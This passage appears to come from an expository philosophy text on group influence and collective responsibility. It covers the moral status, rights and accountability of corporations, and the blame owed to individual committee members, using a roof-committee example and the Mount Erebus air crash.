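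The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. Once there were enough of these committed agents, the rest of the group switched to their name. The number needed depended on the model. An agent's influence therefore came largely from refusing to adjust. The accurate people in Becker and colleagues' networks behaved similarly, but the committed agents had no better information than the others, because no name was more correct than another. They influenced the group but did not control it, since the researchers had set the rules and chosen the members.

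People can also give a machine more influence than it deserves. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2025) ran experiments with 1,401 participants, some of whom made judgements alongside a biased AI system. Those participants became more biased, and more so than people who interacted with other people. They kept the right to give any answer they liked, so this was again a matter of influence. Many did not realise how much the system had affected them, so asking the members of a mixed group who influenced them isn't a reliable way to measure influence.

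### When equal influence improves the result

Equal influence is most useful when nobody knows who is competent. The group with one good and two bad performers could follow one person instead of averaging all three estimates. The expected squared error is 1 if they follow the good performer, 25 if they follow a bad one, and about 5.7 if they average. Following one person is therefore better only if they pick the good performer at least 81% of the time.

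If the group chose whoever was closest on one earlier question, it would identify the good performer only about 77% of the time, so it would still do better to average. If it added up each person's squared errors on two earlier questions, it would identify the good performer about 93% of the time and should follow the person with the smallest total. The gap in skill here is very large. With a smaller gap, the group would need a longer record, but would also lose less by treating everyone equally until it had one.

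Equality also helps when members have independent information. The committee choosing between Adams and Brown failed because facts known to only one person tended not to come up. Giving everyone a turn to speak would make those facts more likely to emerge, which is one plausible reason why groups might do better when their members speak about equally. But a group can get this benefit without giving everyone's opinion equal weight afterwards.

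Equal influence makes a group less accurate when its members differ in skill and know it. The simulated groups show this for estimates, and weighted voting shows it for yes-or-no questions. Equal influence can also slow a group down. The team on the *Palau* has about three minutes for each fix, which is too little time to discuss which landmarks to use before every one.

These conditions can change within the same group. New colleagues have little evidence about one another's abilities, so they have good reason to begin with equal influence. As they learn who is good at what, unequal influence becomes more useful. But an expert with all the influence never finds out what the others would have got right.

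### Equality for other reasons

If two of the tenants are builders, everyone might agree that those two would choose a better roofer than the full committee would. The other tenants could still object to leaving the choice to them, because all the tenants will pay for the roof and live under it.

The philosopher David Estlund objects to rule by experts with the question, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Knowing the right answer gives others a reason to listen to you, but it doesn't by itself give you authority over them. Thomas Christiano argues that when people disagree about how to arrange their common life, giving them an equal say publicly treats them as equals. On this view, giving tenants unequal votes about their roof wrongs them even if the roof turns out well.

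A defender of the builders could answer that the tenants want a dry building more than they want a vote. If the tenants freely agree to let the builders decide, nobody has obviously wronged them, but it then matters that they can withdraw that agreement. The tenants may be owed equal control over the arrangement even if they aren't owed equal influence over each choice. They could let the builders decide and still keep that control by electing them for a year.

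Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue that power should be proportional to what people have at stake. A top-floor tenant whose ceiling leaks would then deserve more say about the roof than someone on the ground floor. This moral argument for unequal power does not depend on who would judge best.

How much equality people are owed probably also depends on the kind of group. Tenants can't easily avoid what their committee decides, but someone who joins an amateur orchestra accepts that the conductor sets the tempo and can leave if they don't like it. The orchestra doesn't seem to wrong its players by not letting them vote on the tempo, though they might reasonably expect a vote on who conducts.

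## What each claim would change about moral status and responsibility

Suppose the roof committee chooses tiles too heavy for the old rafters. In the first snow, part of the roof falls in and injures a tenant. The landlord dissolves the committee, and the tenant wants to know whom to blame.

Dissolving the committee can be bad for the committee itself, and not just its five members, only if things can go well or badly for it. On many views, that requires experience. Whether a member deserves blame depends partly on what that member understood about the tiles and partly on whether he or she had the power to do anything about them.

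The committee's ability to get roofs repaired doesn't show whether any of these claims is true. Someone who infers from it that the committee has experiences may protect something that can't be hurt. Someone who infers that every member understood the plan, or had an equal say in it, may blame people for what they didn't know or couldn't prevent. Waytz and Young (2011) point out that attributing a mind to a group can strongly affect how people assign responsibility to the group and its members, so mistakes about the group can lead people to treat individuals unfairly.

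### Rights for companies

In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit argue that we should hold group agents responsible for what they do but give them fewer rights than individuals. An oil company, for example, should answer for its spills and face especially strict checks. We can justify giving it a right only by what that right does for individual people, and perhaps animals. The right to make contracts passes this test if people benefit from companies being able to hire and trade.

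Critics found this asymmetry hard to justify. List cites Briggs's *The normative standing of group agents* (2012) as an example. If companies and people are agents in exactly the same functional sense, why should only people matter for their own sake? List's answer is roughly this:

1. An agent matters morally for its own sake only if it is capable of phenomenal consciousness.
2. Group agents have no phenomenal consciousness, or hardly any.
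3. So group agents have no significant rights of their own, only rights that serve individuals.

List applies this to *Citizens United*. In that 2010 case, the US Supreme Court ruled that some free-speech rights extend to certain corporations, so the government couldn't limit their political spending. On List's view, a corporation can't claim this right on its own behalf. Defenders of the ruling could argue that it protects people who pool their money to make a political point. If that were true, List's principle would allow the right.

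Other philosophers disagree about whether a group can have responsibilities without having rights. McMahon (1995), in *The Ontological and Moral Status of Organizations*, argues that only individual humans have rights or duties, even if social scientists have good reason to treat organisations as persons. Some people think a corporation with moral agency would have to be a person with a person's rights. They find this absurd, so they deny that corporations are moral agents. Hess (2013), in *If You Tickle Us*, replies that even a corporation's highly sophisticated moral agency doesn't make it that kind of person.

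List calls his argument tentative, mainly because step 2 depends on integrated information theory. But even if a company turned out to be conscious, it wouldn't follow that it mattered in its own right, because List claims only that consciousness is necessary for that. We also wouldn't know which rights the company had. Rabbits presumably have experiences, which gives us a reason not to hurt them but no reason to give them political rights. Similarly, a company's consciousness wouldn't by itself be a reason to let it fund election campaigns.

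### Could a company matter without feeling anything?

Lovett and Riedener (2021), in *Group Agents and Moral Status*, begin with a puzzle about what we owe to organisations:

| Organisation | What it might claim from us | Does the claim seem right? |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | A vote in elections | No |
| Standard Oil | Protection from a break-up, because it has a right to life | No |
| University of Oxford | That someone who promised to set up a graduate programme should do so | Yes |
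| An orphanage in financial trouble | Help from a successful lawyer who grew up there | Yes |

An organisation might have moral claims without having experiences, through either its agency or its interests. If rational agents deserve respect, then breaking a promise to a university may wrong it by interfering with its plans, whether or not it feels anything. If having your desires satisfied is enough to make you better off, and a group agent has functional desires, then the university can be worse off when those desires are frustrated, even if it feels nothing.

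Lovett and Riedener reject both suggestions because each would also support the claims that seem wrong. Breaking up Standard Oil destroys its agency and frustrates its desires far more than a broken promise would. It looks arbitrary to say that agency gives an organisation a claim to promises and gratitude but only welfare gives it a claim to life and a vote, since ending an agent's existence surely impairs its agency too.

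A defender of agency could reply that Standard Oil did have a claim to survive, but that the interests of its customers and competitors outweighed it. Lovett and Riedener say much the same about John D. Rockefeller's interest in keeping his company together. But nobody thinks it would have been right to kill Rockefeller to lower the price of oil. The defender therefore has to explain why the company's claim to survive was so much weaker than Rockefeller's, and the obvious explanation is that he had experiences and the company didn't.

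Lovett and Riedener think organisations only appear to have claims on us. They suggest that people have an interest in taking part in successful group agency. Breaking a promise to the university makes this harder for its present members, so respect for them requires us to treat the university as if it had a claim. Lovett and Riedener don't think our obligations are simply to the individuals we dealt with. The orphanage's staff may all have changed since the lawyer was a child, and buying flowers for the old staff wouldn't fulfil the lawyer's obligation.

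This account assumes that organisations have no welfare because they have no experiences, so it would need revising if they did. Lovett and Riedener also think that taking part in a group is good for people only if they do it willingly. If everyone at the university resented being there, breaking a promise to it would therefore no longer harm this interest, but it would still seem wrong.

### From no experience to no accountability

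List and Pettit assume that a group can be responsible without experiencing anything. Baddorf (2016), in *Phenomenal consciousness, collective mentality, and collective moral responsibility*, denies this for one important kind of responsibility. He uses the philosopher David Shoemaker's distinction between three kinds:

- *Attributability*: others can fittingly admire or despise your character.
- *Answerability*: others can fittingly approve of your judgement or be disappointed by it.
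- *Accountability*: others can fittingly feel anger or gratitude towards you for how you have treated them.

Baddorf accepts that a company can have a ruthless character and make bad decisions. He denies only that it can be accountable in its own right, over and above its members:

1. If groups are not capable of phenomenal consciousness, they do not have minds.
2. If groups do not have minds, they cannot be accountable in their own right.
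3. Groups are not capable of phenomenal consciousness.
4. So groups cannot be accountable in their own right.

In *What it might be like to be a group agent*, Kramer accepts the first two premises for the sake of argument and disputes premise 3. He objects that Baddorf supports it only with intuition and the observation that we would have to change our moral practices if groups could suffer. Kramer is right that this is weak support. Learning that an animal feels pain may also require us to treat it differently, but that isn't evidence that the animal feels no pain.

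But Baddorf's claim is more modest than Kramer suggests. He sets aside imaginary cases such as Block's nation and limits premise 3 to actual groups and those we might realistically create. Showing that some possible group could be conscious therefore doesn't refute him. Even if a group were slightly conscious, Kramer allows that it might have too little of a mind to be accountable.

Baddorf supports premise 1 with Terence Horgan and Uriah Kriegel's theory that a mind has a core of conscious states, and that unconscious states such as memories count as mental because of their connections to that core. A printed sentence is also about something, but on this theory it isn't a mental state because it has no such connections. Overgaard and Salice (2021) support the premise separately in *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis*, arguing that a state is a belief only if its owner is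 disposed to access its content in a conscious judgement, so a group without consciousness can't literally believe anything.

Functionalists will reject both arguments, because they think a state is a belief if it functions as one. This disagreement matters less than it seems, since Baddorf's main defence of premise 2 doesn't need any claim about minds. He says that when people wrong us, we want them not only to apologise and behave better, but also to feel something of what it was like for us. A company without experiences can't do that, so it is the wrong target for this kind of anger.

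Gunnar Björnsson and Hess argue that a company can have a functional counterpart of guilt, a kind of internal disorder that makes it recognise its wrongdoing, apologise sincerely and change. Baddorf replies that guilt can do all this even when nobody has done anything morally wrong. A gym teacher, for example, might shame a pupil into noticing his poor performance, apologising to his teammates and playing better. Baddorf thinks anger at a wrong also aims for the offender's pain to be part of how they come to appreciate what they did.

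Hess defends corporate moral agency on other grounds in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018). Hess argues that a firm with no consciousness of its own can act on principles that everyone could follow, treat humanity as an end in itself, and give itself those principles out of respect for the moral law. It can also draw on insights that come from empathy, which its employees would presumably supply. For instance, a clerk moved by a customer's letter might get a cruel policy changed. Baddorf could agree that this improves the firm's decisions and still insist that only the clerk has felt anything.

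Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, makes a more general case that doesn't depend on groups being agents. Semler argues that an agent can act intentionally, have moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons without being conscious. An agent that had never felt pain could still know how pain affects people, that they want to avoid it and that causing it is bad. Semler concedes that praise meant to make such an agent happy would be out of place, but the agent could still deserve praise if it helped a stranger because that was the right thing to do.

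One could say the same about blame. A company might deserve our anger even if it couldn't feel sorry. Baddorf would probably call this answerability rather than accountability, so part of the dispute is about what accountability means. People who are angry at a wrong also probably don't always want the wrongdoer to feel sorry. Someone whose water a factory has polluted may want clean water, compensation and an admission of fault, and stop being angry once she gets them.

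Baddorf also defends premise 2 by arguing that a group's states are about something only because an ideal observer would find it useful to interpret them that way, and that nobody becomes accountable just because it is useful to treat them as accountable. This defence relies on much the same theory of mind as premise 1, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who rejects that theory.

Baddorf's conclusion changes little about how we should treat companies. He accepts that we can criticise and punish them, and even feel outrage at what happened. If he is right, there is no point in wanting an oil company to feel remorse, but we can still make it pay for the clean-up.

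### What members have to answer for

Palermos (2022), in *Responsibility in epistemic collaborations*, asks what individual members are still responsible for if their group is responsible as a whole. He is mainly interested in *epistemic responsibility*, which concerns how carefully people form their beliefs. A research team can have it as a group because its members keep checking one another. For example, if an experimenter's data look weak, the team's mathematician may notice and alert the physicist. Palermos thinks the team can be epistemically responsible even if no member fully understands how it works.

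Palermos says that if we can trace an error to a particular person, that person may bear part of the responsibility but never all of it, because the group's checks must also have failed. A team that replaced everyone who had made a mistake but kept the same procedures could still make the same mistakes.

This is good practical advice, but it doesn't show that the group deserves blame for the rest. If a confusing form keeps causing errors, we should redesign it, but nobody would blame the form. To show that the group is different, Palermos needs the claim that it is an agent that can be responsible, not just an arrangement that needs fixing.

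He also considers the sceptical view that individual members bear no epistemic responsibility at all. Wikipedia, for example, relies on other people to correct false statements. If a false statement survives and misleads readers, perhaps the whole project is responsible and not the editor who wrote the statement. This is easier to accept if the editor made an honest mistake than if he lied.

Palermos argues that even if the sceptic is right, members can be responsible in other ways. People who work together often make joint commitments, and the others can rebuke anyone who breaks one. He calls this *structural responsibility*. It needn't be moral, since a bank robber who doesn't turn up for the robbery lets the gang down without doing anything morally wrong. It can also be legal if there is a contract.

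### Petra knew, and Simon could have stopped it

In the heavy tiles example, Petra, who used to work for a surveyor, realises that the rafters won't hold the tiles. She votes against them and loses by four votes to one. Simon, who knows nothing about rafters, doesn't understand the danger and votes for the tiles. He also has to sign the contract before work can begin, and he is free to refuse. So Petra understands the danger but doesn't have Simon's power to stop the work.

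It would be unfair to blame them equally just because they sat on the same committee. It would also be too quick to excuse them both because neither had both the understanding and the power. We need to ask what else each of them could have done:

| | Petra | Simon |
|---|---|---|
| Understood the danger? | Yes | No |
| Could stop the work alone? | No | Yes |
| What else could they have done? | Explain the danger to Simon | Ask a surveyor before signing |
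| What might we blame them for? | Keeping quiet | Not asking, if he had reason to |

We can use Dahl's measure of power to see how much Petra could have done. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that Simon will refuse to sign if she explains the danger, and a 0.05 chance if she doesn't:

M = 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55

Petra has no veto, but she has a lot of influence over Simon, who does. If she voted no without telling anyone why, she failed to use that influence, and we can blame her for that. If Simon never listened to her, M would be zero and her silence towards him would matter much less. She might still have had a duty to warn the tenant on the top floor.

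Simon's ignorance excuses him only if it was reasonable. If the builder had mentioned that the new tiles were twice as heavy as the old ones, Simon should have asked whether the rafters could hold them. Because he could refuse to sign, he also had more reason to check than the others did. But if nothing suggested a problem and he took the usual precautions, he deserves little or no blame, even though he could have prevented the accident by not signing.

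One person's blame also doesn't reduce the other's. If Petra kept quiet and Simon ignored the builder's remark, his carelessness doesn't make her silence any less serious.

Now suppose that Petra did email Simon, but the message never arrived, and that Simon did ask a surveyor, who made an honest mistake. The committee's members had enough knowledge and power between them to prevent the accident, but perhaps none of them did anything wrong.

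Baddorf describes a real accident that seems to have been like this. In 1979 an Air New Zealand plane flew into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing everyone on board. Someone had changed the autopilot's route, and the crash would very probably not have happened if the pilot had known. Airline staff usually told pilots about such changes informally, shortly before take-off, but this time nobody did. According to Baddorf, investigators found that no individual had the job of telling the pilot, and that neither the staff on duty nor the people who designed the informal system were responsible for the crash.

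This may not excuse everyone. A person who knew about the new route, and had reason to think that the pilot didn't, should have told him even if doing so was nobody's job. But if no individual was at fault, we can still criticise the airline for relying on such an informal system and make it compensate the families. Whether it would also be fitting for the families to be angry with the airline itself depends on whether a group has to be able to feel something to be accountable.
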